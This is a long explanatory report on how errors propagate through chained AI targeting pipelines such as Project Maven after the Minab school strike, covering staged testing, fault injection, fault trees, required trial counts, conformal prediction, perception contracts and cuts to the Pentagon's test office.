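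The audit stage reported damage in all 141 of its correctly formatted outputs on damaged evidence. Six of those outputs also carried a marker for false assurance. The recovery stage fixed none of the 112 cases where its output was correctly formatted.

A software check that tested only the format of the outputs would have accepted a larger share of the answers based on worse evidence. At the decision stage, 85 percent of outputs had the required format when the evidence had lost details in a summary, compared with 51 percent when the evidence was clean.

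The scores come from the model's own coded outputs, in a single run with one model. The detection rate needs a false-alarm rate beside it, because a stage that flagged every case would also detect all the damage. Rahman adds that recovery might succeed with a different model, a way to retrieve more evidence, or a human reviewer. This is reasonable for the missing details, which a later stage can restore only by going back to a source that still has them.

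### How Maven changed after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the school strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source intelligence and strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

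Ways of rechecking a target differ in how much new information they add. If Maven reassesses a target using only the old database entry, its assessment will probably match that entry. This check can still reveal a contradiction in the file that people overlooked, such as a football pitch in the image of a "naval" building. Fresh imagery adds evidence of changes at the site.

Open sources help most with errors like the one at Minab, because they describe civilian life independently of the target file. The Decoder reports that experts quoted by the Los Angeles Times suggested automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. But public maps leave out many buildings, so a map that shows no school doesn't prove there isn't one. An enemy could also list a missile depot as a clinic. A flag should therefore lead to a closer look rather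 than settle the question.

Officials argue that the software can help review far more records than analysts could by hand. They stress that commanders keep the decision and that Maven does not select or remove targets independently. This addresses the fear of a machine choosing targets alone, but it also means that a correct warning has no effect unless somebody acts on it. Before the Minab strike, commanders reportedly approved old targets despite alerts.

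Some defense officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence could lead to deadly mistakes. One reason is that Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst uses a Maven flag to take a school off one strike list but nobody changes the underlying entry, the school can reappear on the next list. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one, according to The Decoder, so a correction can still get lost, as the analyst's 2019 note did.

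There are no public figures for how many errors the new checks catch or how often they flag correct entries, and both rates affect how many errors analysts can find. Suppose 50 of 5,000 fixed targets have a wrong label, and a check flags 40 of the 50 along with 10 percent of the correct entries. Analysts would receive 535 flags. If they had time to investigate 100 of them, they would find about 7 of the wrong labels. If open-source data cut the false flags to 2 percent of correct entries, they would find about 29 in the same number of investigations.

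Better software would therefore help, but people still have to investigate the flags. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a dying career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that by 2017 he could already barely find people to fill the jobs.

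## How do engineers test a system built from separately tested parts?

Engineers test these systems in stages. They set requirements for the whole system, test each part, test the connections between parts, run the assembled system on cases with known answers, and finally have real users operate it in realistic conditions. Later stages reveal errors that earlier ones can't, but each trial costs much more.

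The US military divides testing into two phases, described in the National Academies' study of Air Force AI, *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). Developmental testing checks whether components and the assembled system meet their technical specifications. Operational testing measures whether typical personnel can carry out the mission with the system in conditions close to combat. For aircraft, operational testing traditionally starts only after developmental testing has ended.

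### From requirements to real users

The whole pipeline might have to list at least 90 percent of the launchers in an area within 20 minutes, keep non-launchers to at most 1 in 100 approved targets, and meet both limits in snow and under camouflage. Designers then divide the permitted errors among the stages. If detection, classification and ranking lose at most 4, 4 and 2 percent of the launchers they receive, the chain will keep at least 90 percent, even if errors at different stages are correlated.

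That budget is useful only if developers train their models for the same goal. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a chemical weapons detector. If the contract rewards only a high detection rate, training will penalize missed attacks so heavily that false alarms may make the device unusable. The guidebook adds that a general-purpose score such as F1 is almost never the best training goal for a military mission.

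| Level of test | What testers do | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Run one model on labelled inputs | Misses, false alarms, poor calibration | Effects of bad inputs from other stages |
| Interface | Send known records across a connection | Lost timestamps, mismatched coordinates, dropped probabilities | Wrong content in the correct format |
| Integration | Run the whole chain on recorded scenes with known answers | Propagated errors, correlated errors, badly matched thresholds | Users' behavior, out-of-date live databases |
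| Operational | Have real units use the system in realistic conditions | Overload, automation bias, misunderstood warnings | Rare errors, enemy tactics that nobody has tried |

Even a single component is harder to test when it is a learned model than when it is most other kinds of equipment. Engineers normally measure performance at a few points and assume that it changes smoothly between them. That assumption can fail for a learned model. A detector might find launchers when the sun is at 30 and 50 degrees but miss them at 40, where a shadow crosses the launch tube. The Department of Defense guidebook therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. To find the worst cases, testers can use each test result to choose the next input, moving towards conditions in which the model does badly.

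Even if a model resists small changes in its input, the system around it may not, because interactions between parts and people can cause new failures. The guidebook makes this point about runtime assurance, a safety measure in which a monitor switches from the main model to a simpler, more dependable backup model when the main one appears unreliable. Testers must check the monitor, the switch and the backup as well as the main model. If the backup is a person instead, testers must also check for fatigue, slow responses and bias.

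Operational tests matter because measures of module and system performance may not correlate directly with operational performance, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns. In a targeting exercise, for example, the software might supply 200 correct records an hour to a team that can examine only 40.

### Finding the stage that causes the loss

Suppose an integration test shows that only 55 of 100 launchers reach the final list. A perfect-input test can help find where the other 45 were lost. Testers replace one stage's output with correct answers, leave the later stages unchanged and run the chain again. The numbers below are invented.

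| What testers correct | Launchers on the final list |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 |
| Boxes around the launchers the detector found | 67 |
| All boxes, including those for launchers the detector missed | 80 |
| Labels of the launchers the detector found | 81 |
| All boxes and all labels | 95 |

Correcting all the boxes adds 25 launchers, and correcting only the labels adds 26. Both groups include the same 12 launchers, which the detector found but boxed badly, so the classifier mistyped them. Either a detector that draws better boxes or a classifier that copes with poor ones would recover these 12, so each correction, viewed alone, makes the component it fixes look like the main problem. Another 13 need better detection, 14 need better classification, and one needs both. The remaining 5 are lost in ranking even with perfect inputs.

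Testers who correct the stages in only one order would attribute the 12 shared losses to whichever stage they corrected first. Trying both orders takes little extra work and shows developers which losses they can prevent by correcting either stage.

The test has its own bias. If developers trained the classifier on the detector's loose boxes, perfect boxes may lower its score because they differ from its training data, much as an improved detector can harm the stage after it. The test also requires access to every intermediate output, which a government tester may not have. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), an article from the Pentagon's test office, notes that many methods from AI research are inadequate for defense programs because separate organizations develop and test the systems.

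### Injecting faults

In fault injection, the reverse of a perfect-input test, testers put a known error into a working chain and record how far it travels. They might shift a bounding box by 3 metres between the detector and the classifier. Further along, they might change a label from truck to launcher, delete a timestamp, or send the same report twice under different names. For each fault, they count how often it changes the final list and how often anyone receives a warning.

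This method is well suited to outdated database entries, which a test on new images would not reveal. Testers could copy the target database, add 100 outdated entries for buildings that are now schools or clinics, and have a normal team work through the list. If 60 of the 100 reach approval, the checks stop 40 percent of such errors. The drill would also show whether a database warning about an entry's age appears on the screen where officers approve targets, which remains unresolved for the Minab strike.

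A fault-injection test measures what happens after a fault, but not how often the fault occurs. To estimate the number of wrong approvals, testers need both. If 50 of 5,000 real entries are wrong and 60 percent of wrong entries get through, about 30 false targets would be approved. The injected faults also have to resemble real ones, since a school wrongly listed as a target is easier to catch if its name is painted on the roof than if it occupies a former barracks.

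### Fault trees, failure modes and unsafe interactions

Some failures are too rare or dangerous to wait for in a test, so engineers also analyze the design on paper.

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works backwards through its possible causes. Take the approval of a school as a military target. For this to happen, the database entry must be wrong and every later check must fail. Suppose that 1 percent of entries are wrong, and that a record review, an image comparison and an officer miss 20, 20 and 60 percent of wrong entries. If the checks fail independently, about 1.2 of 5,000 entries would be wrong and get through:

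5,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.2

The checks can also fail from a common cause. If all three relied on the same outdated file in half of the cases, none could catch the error in those cases, and about 26 wrong entries would get through, more than 20 times as many as without the shared file. A fault tree that leaves out the shared file would produce a precise but badly misleading number.

In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part can fail, trace the consequences of each failure, and look for a way to detect it.

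| Part | Possible failure | Consequence | How staff could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Misses launchers under trees | Later stages never receive them | Search a sample of discarded images |
| Classifier | Labels a crane as a launcher with high confidence | The crane enters the ranking as a launcher | Compare with another kind of sensor |
| Ranking model | Puts a poorly supported record near the top | Officers review it before better ones | Show the uncertainty beside the score |
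| Target database | Keeps an old label after a building changes use | Each check may repeat the same error | Compare with independent, recent sources |

The list is a good way to find failures that no one would notice. But engineers usually consider one failure at a time, and many accidents require two or three together.

Accidents can also happen when nothing has broken. Nancy Leveson, who conducted the 27-program experiment with John Knight, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find how. Analysts first name the outcomes they must prevent, such as an attack on a school. They then draw a diagram showing what each person or program controls and what information it receives in return. For every control action, such as approving a target, they ask when it would be dangerous to take it, omit it, take it at the wrong time, or continue it for too long. Finally, they work out what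 could cause each dangerous case.

Approving a target with an outdated label is dangerous, but a careful officer might do so if the database's age warning doesn't reach the strike board, as may have happened before the Minab strike. Testing the database, the board and the officer separately would find no fault, because all three follow their specifications.

The analysis leads to a new requirement for the whole system. For example, the board could show when somebody last verified each label and block approval if the date is missing. An interface test can then check that the date reaches the board. However, STPA does not produce probabilities, and it depends on analysts thinking of the dangerous situation.

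### How many trials are enough?

If a pipeline completes a test without an error, its true error rate could still be above zero. The usual calculation asks how many successes in a row would be unlikely from a system that isn't good enough. For an error rate of p, the probability of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below p, testers need enough trials to satisfy:

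(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

To show with 95 percent confidence that a system's error rate is below 1 percent, engineers need 299 trials without an error. For a limit of 0.1 percent, they need 2,995. If one error occurs in the test for the 1 percent limit, the number of trials required rises to 473.

A good system can easily fail a test that requires 299 trials without an error. A pipeline with a real error rate of 0.5 percent, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of passing. Testers who want good systems to pass must plan for more trials and allow some errors.

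The trials must also be independent and representative. Ten pictures of each of 30 sites make 300 pictures, but errors at the same site tend to coincide. If their correlation is 0.5, the 300 pictures are equivalent to about 55 independent trials, by the same formula that reduced nine language models to about two votes. If there are no errors in 55 trials, engineers can conclude only that the error rate is below about 5 percent.

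The 299 trials apply to one mix of conditions. A commander who wanted the same assurance for every combination of four kinds of weather, three kinds of terrain, and targets with and without camouflage would need 299 trials for each of 24 combinations, or 7,176 in total. At four drone flights a day, the original 299 trials would take 75 days, and 2,995 would take about two years.

In targeting, if one vehicle in 1,000 is a launcher, testers would have to examine about 299,000 vehicles in ordinary traffic to encounter 299 launchers. They can put launchers on a test range instead, but they must correct the measured precision for the real base rate. They may also learn little about other types of launcher from 299 trials with the same three launchers. An enemy can also change its camouflage nets, decoys or routes after the test, so that the trials no longer represent wartime conditions.

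Very low error rates are especially hard to demonstrate when the ground truth is uncertain. If the reference labels are wrong 2 percent of the time, even a perfect pipeline would appear to make about 6 errors in 299 trials. If the pipeline and the reference labels rely on the same mistaken file, the resulting errors would be counted as successes.

The Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently assesses whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) acknowledges that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible". The report recommends using simulation to cover more situations, provided that testers keep comparing the simulation's predictions with physical tests. Even a million simulated trials won't show how a detector handles a real orchard if the simulator draws every tree the same way.

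Before a campaign, a military could run a useful end-to-end test with much less work by drawing 299 records at random from its approved list of fixed targets and having people verify them using independent evidence. At 30 minutes each, this would take about 150 hours. If 1 percent of the list were wrong, the sample would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one wrong record, although the reviewers would still have to recognize it. Like the sample check of Lavender, this audit measures only the precision of that day's list, and it wouldn't apply to mobile launchers that appear after the war starts.

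### Testing again after every change

Regression testing means repeating old tests after a change to check that what used to work still does. In a pipeline, engineers have to rerun the whole chain, because a new detector changes the inputs of every later stage. A new database, sensor or threshold can do the same.

Engineers should compare the old and new versions of the chain case by case. Suppose the old version handles 900 of 1,000 recorded scenes correctly and the new one handles 910. The new version might have fixed 10 scenes and broken none, or fixed 50 and broken 40. If most of those 40 scenes show launchers under trees, a commander fighting in a forest should probably keep the old version.

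Rerunning old test scenes helps find new faults, but the scenes gradually become less useful as independent evidence because developers adjust the system until it passes. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) addresses this by requiring a separate test set that developers never receive. This set must share no examples with the training data, must include unfamiliar cases, and should grow over time. The manual also calls for automated regression tests and a plan that defines which changes will require new operational testing.

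Frequent updates multiply the amount of testing. If a pipeline has four models and each receives a separate update every month, 48 versions of the chain will enter service in a year, and running 299 fresh trials on every version would take 14,352 trials. Several versions may also be in use at once. The National Academies note that many forward units lack the fast connections that commercial update systems rely on, and may have to retrain and test models in the field.

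### When the right answers arrive late or never

After release, engineers need to know whether the pipeline is still accurate, but a unit may not learn what a detected object was for weeks, if ever. In *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021), Shankar and Parameswaran propose estimating current accuracy from past accuracy on similar cases.

Suppose a classifier was right about 95 percent of vehicles in the open and 70 percent of those under trees. This week it processes 200 in the open and 800 under trees. Its estimated accuracy is:

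(200 × 0.95 + 800 × 0.70) / 1,000 = 75 percent

The estimate gives an early warning, without new labels, that the mix of cases has become harder. But it assumes accuracy within each group is unchanged. If the enemy starts covering the vehicles under trees with a new kind of net, true accuracy could fall to 40 percent while the estimate stays at 75 percent.

Engineers can also test whether the inputs have changed. Shankar and Parameswaran warn that these tests often produce too many alarms. A model may use thousands of features, some of which will vary with the season, and in a large dataset even a harmless difference can be statistically significant. Operators who receive such alarms every day will probably start to ignore them.

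Engineers can use disagreements to choose which cases to examine. The National Academies describe fleets of self-driving cars that save data when the software and the driver disagree. A targeting unit could save every case in which an analyst rejected a detection or two sensors produced different results. This would miss errors that caused no disagreement, so the unit should also examine a random sample of the remaining cases.

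Late labels are useful only if staff can match them to the model that made the prediction, so each record needs the version of every model and database that contributed to it. Otherwise, a damage report that arrives in June could lead developers to blame the June model for an error its predecessor made in April. The first labels to arrive may also be unrepresentative, because analysts can assess a wrecked launcher in open desert sooner than a collapsed building in a city.

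Under the Department of Defense manual, testers must support monitoring after release, which includes detecting changes in the data promptly and being able to return to an earlier version. Restoring only the old detector may not be enough if developers have since adjusted the classifier to the new one. Engineers should keep a complete set of versions that they tested together and be able to restore the whole set.

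### What US military guidance requires

The manual comes close to directly addressing the problem of chained models. It says to expect several models in an AI-enabled system and requires testers to consider "each model and the combined outcomes of such models". Testers must also check how the models work with other components and with people. The February 2025 guidebook also calls for measuring components, subsystems, complete systems and whole missions.

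Neither document sets a maximum error rate for a targeting pipeline or gives a method for calculating one from the scores of its stages. The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature, so it doesn't cover a stage in which a language model summarizes detections.

The guidance is still changing. The Department of Defense (2025) issued a companion guidebook on autonomous systems in September 2025. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, the Pentagon planned to revise its main testing policies by the end of 2026. DOT&E has also said it will overhaul its policies and manuals.

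Written guidance may have had little effect on Project Maven. In 2023, the National Academies found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable way to integrate, test and sustain AI. They cited Maven as an example of AI that the service had added to a major program after fielding, outside the usual acquisition process. One speaker told the study committee, "We are not classically trained to do this."

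DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report has no entry for Maven among its department-wide or Army programs, though it covers the F-35 fighter and a joint command-and-control system. The office says it is helping to coordinate operational assessments of kill chains that involve several services, which is the right level to look for propagated errors. It has published no results from such an assessment for Maven.

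Maven has no public entry, but any test results could be in a classified document, where outsiders can't use them to judge its reliability. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that two members of Congress asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to justify classifying weapons reports that the test office used to publish.

### The cuts to the test office

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate duplicate functions and those the law didn't require. He argued that the office slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. Former senior defense officials warned that the cuts could remove an important independent check.

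GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office's authorized civilian positions fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. Its oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The number of programs per position rose from about 3 before the cuts to nearly 6 immediately afterwards, then fell to about 4 in January.

These averages don't reflect the loss of specialists. Staff told GAO that they had to take on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They said this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

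Oversight was also thin for programs on the Pentagon's faster acquisition route. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026) reports that DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of these programs, but had only 15 of them on its list in February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only 3 of its 10 authorized positions at that time.

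### Field first or test first?

Hegseth argued for speed in a January 2026 strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wrote that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He called for new commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release and listed testing among the possible "blockers" to fielding. The memo also creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department would treat such barriers as operational risks.

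There is a good argument for releasing updates quickly. Suppose an old detector misses 20 launchers in 100 and a new one probably misses 10. If the force searches for 100 launchers a month, delaying the new detector for a three-month test would lead to about 30 extra misses. Even with a 10 percent chance that the update is bad and misses 50, releasing it immediately would reduce expected misses from 20 to 14 a month. An enemy also won't wait for a yearly test cycle, and real operations provide conditions that no test range can reproduce.

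The calculation is less favourable for false targets. A bad update could send officers hundreds of wrong records in a day, and a later update can't undo a strike based on one of them. Developers also learn about errors from field use only if somebody discovers them. The memo calls for measures of deployment speed, operational cycle time, usage and mission impact, but not specifically for an end-to-end error rate. Heavy use of Maven would count as success on the usage measure even if many of its target records were wrong.

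People can support more testing without wanting slow development. The National Academies argue that safe deployment requires repeated cycles of monitoring, retraining and testing, and GAO has recommended that developmental and operational testers plan an iterative, integrated approach. The harder disagreement is over whether independent testers should be able to delay an update.

For many updates, a shadow test would reduce the conflict. The old and new chains process the same live data, but staff act only on the old chain's output. If the two final lists differ on 60 records, analysts spending half an hour on each could examine them all in about 30 hours. They could then release the update within days if it performed better, or reject it before it affected a strike. A shadow test can't reveal errors that both chains make, so the team would still need to check a random sample of the records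 on which the lists agree.

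## Can the reliability of the whole be guaranteed from the parts?

Engineers can sometimes prove a reliability figure for a whole pipeline without testing every combination of conditions. Most of these proofs assume that the cases the pipeline handles in use resemble the cases the engineers measured, and an enemy has good reason to make that assumption false.

### Sets of answers instead of single answers

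Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. To calibrate a vehicle classifier, engineers run it on 999 labelled vehicles that it didn't see in training. They score each result as one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true type, so worse mistakes get higher scores. For a rate of 90%, they sort the scores and take the 900th smallest, say 0.7. The classifier then reports every type to which it gives a probability of at least 0.3. A clear launcher might produce the set {launcher}, and a half-hidden one {launcher, fuel truck}.

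If a new vehicle comes from the same source as the 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it has a 90 percent chance of being in the first 900. For n calibration cases and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score:

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which simply produces larger sets.

*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to detectors. The procedure first sets the confidence threshold that decides which boxes to keep, then calculates how much to widen each box and which types to list for it. The permitted error rates add up, so 5 percent for location and 5 percent for type give 10 percent for both together. Neither rate can be lower than the rate for the confidence threshold, because even the widest margin can't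 recover an object that the threshold removed.

The proof requires an error measure that never rises as the detector keeps more boxes, so the first step penalizes a detector for keeping too few boxes but not for keeping too many. The guarantee therefore does not limit false alarms.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so it is weak when targets are rare. In a search for 10 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, a 99 percent guarantee for types permits about 100 wrong sets. These could include all 10 launchers, or they could all be ordinary vehicles reported as {launcher}, in which case at most 10 of 110 such reports would be right. Calibrating each type separately solves the problem of missed launchers but not that of false reports, since 1 percent of the ordinary vehicles is still about 100.

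### One threshold for the whole pipeline

If engineers calibrate three stages separately at 90 percent, all three prediction sets are guaranteed to be right together at least 70 percent of the time. The Bonferroni correction raises that guarantee to 90 percent, however the errors overlap, by limiting each stage to a third of the permitted 10 percent error, or 3.3 percent. It can make the sets larger than necessary when the stages tend to fail together.

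PASC, which Kotte published in May 2026, calibrates each case's worst score across the stages instead. If three stages score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3 on a case, the case gets 0.6. Engineers sort these worst scores and choose a threshold as before. If the worst score is within the threshold, all the others are too, so a single guarantee covers the whole chain.

Kotte tested the method on the pipeline that finds and identifies names in news text. Coverage in the table is the share of cases in which all three stages were within their thresholds.

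| Method | Coverage with a 90% target | Coverage with an 80% target | Hardest fifth of cases, 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calibration | 86.5% | 65.7% | 30% |
| Bonferroni | 93.4% | 88.7% | 67% |
| PASC | 96.4% | 76.6% | 82% |

With the 90 percent target, all three methods produced sets averaging 1.083 answers, so PASC achieved higher coverage without larger sets. But all of PASC's failures were in the hardest fifth of cases, as measured by the first model's confidence. A unit whose targets were mostly hard cases, such as launchers under trees, would get much lower coverage than the average.

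PASC also missed its 80 percent target. Its guarantee probably failed because the calibration and test sentences differed slightly, apparently through ordinary variation in news text. With a 95 percent target, the name-finding stage reached 90.6 percent on the original test set. When Kotte shuffled the calibration and test sets together and split them again at random, the same stage averaged 95.0 percent.

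A more serious problem is that Kotte calculated the scores from each model's confidence in its own top answer, without using the true answer. The coverage figures therefore measure how often the models were confident enough, not how often they were right. This also weakens the 86.5 percent figure as evidence of how often separately calibrated stages succeed together. The theorem is still sound, and engineers could apply it to scores based on true answers.

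The same flaw affects the tests on unfamiliar text. PASC kept 100 percent coverage on Twitter posts and Wikipedia articles, while coverage with separate calibration fell to 65 and 59 percent respectively. A convincing decoy would also count as covered by this measure, because the classifier would be confident about it. Kotte warns that the method tolerates moderate change but is not immune to deliberate attack.

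### Contracts between stages

A contract specifies what a stage's output is guaranteed to satisfy when its input meets certain conditions. Engineers then prove that the next stage is safe for any output that satisfies the guarantee. For example, a detector's contract might guarantee positions accurate to within 5 metres for unobstructed vehicles in daylight, and the next stage might use that limit to decide how large an area to search.

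Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, built a perception contract for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. A neural network finds key points on the runway, and a second program uses them to calculate the aircraft's position. The team sampled about 40,000 combinations of position and lighting and fitted limits to the errors. They calculated every path the aircraft could take if its errors stayed within those limits. If a path left the safe corridor, they divided the starting positions into smaller groups, removed the lighting conditions that caused large errors, and tried again.

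Twelve rounds produced a set of lighting conditions in which a safe landing could be proved. All 30 simulated landings in those conditions were safe, while 8 of 10 in the removed conditions were unsafe. For a racing drone, all 20 flights in the conditions covered by the proof succeeded, and 19 of 20 outside them failed.

The analysis also found a failure that testing one factor at a time might miss. In normal light, glare from the sun at some angles hid the runway markings, but in dim light the sun at the same angles helped the camera.

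These proofs assume that every position estimate stays within the limits. In the samples, only 92.4 percent of estimates did so for the aircraft and 72.4 percent for the drone. Even in the 30 safe landings, about 14 of every 1,000 estimates fell outside the limits. The aircraft could recover because new images kept arriving, but a target record with a wrong position may never get a second image.

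*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses such contracts while a system is running. Its software takes each estimate of a car's position, works out which true positions could have produced it, and acts on the most dangerous one. In simulation, all 54 driving scenarios were safe with perfect position data, but 45 were unsafe with the real vision models, so perception caused every failure. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe while adding an average of 2.8 percent to the driving time. In the other 12, the true position was outside the range the software had calculated.

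Acting on the most dangerous possibility works in driving because a response that is safe in the worst case is also safe in milder ones. Targeting has no equivalent rule. If a vehicle could be either a bus or a launcher, holding fire protects the people inside if it is a bus, but endangers the people it might hit if it is a launcher.

Contracts can also reduce the amount of testing. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) studied an emergency braking system that uses the median of three distance readings. The manufacturer guarantees the radar for cars above a certain width and the laser for air without rain or snow. If both are accurate, the median must be too, whatever the third sensor reports. This reasoning covered 35 percent of the simulated conditions without any tests, so the team could spend eight hours of simulation on the other 65 percent. They could then guarantee success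 in at least 94.59 percent of cases, compared with 91.55 percent from testing the whole system for the same time. For a drone, the figures were 99.81 and 99.61 percent.

The improvement depends on what the manufacturers promise and how often the promised conditions occur. If a system never failed in the guaranteed conditions, which occurred 35 percent of the time, and succeeded 92 percent of the time in the others, its overall success rate would be 94.8 percent. If an enemy moved only in snow, which the guarantee doesn't cover, the rate would fall to 92 percent, or lower if snow was the hardest of the tested conditions.

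Contracts suit quantities such as position and time better than identity. A position error of 3 metres is small and the next stage can allow for it, but confusing a bus with a launcher is never a small error. The connections between stages also need checking. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that contracts are not enough if the interface changes the meaning of what it carries. For example, a target board might show the date somebody last opened a record, while the next stage treats it as the date somebody last verified the building's use. Every stage could then meet its contract and the pipeline could still approve a school as a target.

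### Models fitted to past failures

Engineers can also estimate from failure records how errors spread. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* models each error as temporarily raising the next stage's error rate. The records don't show which errors were caused by earlier ones, so the method estimates this from their timing. For example, if a classifier normally makes 2 errors a day and a recent detector fault has temporarily added 1 a day, there is a one-in-three chance that the classifier's next error was caused by the detector fault.

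The study simulated drives in changing weather and made detectors fail in two 50-second periods out of 200 seconds. It fitted the model to the first 180 seconds and predicted the number of errors in the last 20. The forecast does not guarantee a limit on the number of errors, and the study leaves tests on real operating data to future work.

Three of its assumptions are doubtful for targeting:

- Each stage has a constant error rate of its own, but a new camouflage net could double a detector's error rate overnight.
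- Errors spread only from the stage immediately before. In targeting, a wrong database entry can mislead fusion, ranking and the reviewing officer directly.
- Parallel models err independently once the analyst accounts for outside conditions such as weather. The camera and lidar detectors that Cao and colleagues compared still missed too many of the same objects after an adjustment for distance.

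The method also saves computing time by dividing the record into short periods and ignoring effects that cross from one period to the next. If a wrong database entry misled people for years, the method would attribute most of the entry's effects to the later stages.

### Passing several possibilities forward

A pipeline can avoid some errors by delaying its choice between interpretations. Suppose a detector gives a 60 percent chance that box A is the right outline of a vehicle and a 40 percent chance that box B is. The classifier gives a 30 percent chance of a launcher in box A and 90 percent in box B. A pipeline that passes on only the likelier box reports 30 percent, whereas one that passes on both reports:

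0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.54

The general rule is to add up the final probabilities for all combinations of intermediate answers, weighting each by the probability of that combination. With 5 possible answers at each of 4 stages, there are up to 625 combinations, so designers usually keep only the most likely ones or draw a random sample, as Finkel and colleagues did with language software. If a badly calibrated detector gives a decoy a 99 percent chance of being real, passing on the other 1 percent helps very little.

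Joint training goes further by adjusting all the models together to reduce errors in the final output. It can penalize the detector more for missing a launcher than for drawing a loose box around a truck, and the classifier learns to handle the boxes it will actually receive. Zhu and colleagues' driving planner improved when they trained it on the results of its own movements, although that was one model in a loop, not a chain of models.

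When the models are trained jointly, their intermediate outputs may lose their ordinary meaning. If the detector passes on a list of numbers that only the classifier can use, an analyst has no box to reject, and testers can't substitute a correct one to find the source of an error. Engineers also can't write a contract for an output that nobody can interpret. Designers can partly avoid this by also training each model to produce correct boxes and labels, perhaps with a small loss of final accuracy. Even then, every update changes all the stages at once, so earlier test results for the separate parts no longer apply.

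Joint training can't include the whole targeting process. It can't correct an old database entry or change how an officer responds to a warning, and it needs many cases where the right final answer is known.

### When an enemy changes the cases

Suppose a conformal method guarantees that 90 percent of launchers will have the right type in their prediction sets, and the enemy then puts a fifth of its launchers under a new kind of net. The guarantee still applies to the other four-fifths, so it ensures only 72 percent overall. A commander who doesn't know how many launchers are under nets can't calculate even that figure. Recalibrating on recent, verified cases would help, but the enemy can change the nets again before the unit has collected enough cases.

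The sets can still be a useful warning. If a half-hidden vehicle produces a set such as {launcher, fuel truck, bus}, the pipeline can send it to an analyst or request another sensor pass. This works for inputs that confuse the classifier, but a good decoy produces the single answer {launcher} and so raises no warning.

An enemy can make a contract's promise false without invalidating the proof of what follows from it. If engineers have proved that a strike stays clear of a nearby clinic whenever the position error is below 10 metres, that proof still holds in snow or under camouflage. The unit therefore knows that it has to measure the position error before the strike, which it could do with an independent position fix. The map of conditions outside the proof is also useful, because Li and colleagues' systems failed in 27 of 30 simulated runs under those conditions.

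STPA can produce requirements that don't depend on statistics from earlier cases, such as blocking approval of any record without a recent verification date. This rule works whatever the enemy does and however confident the models are, but it can't detect whether a recent label is wrong.
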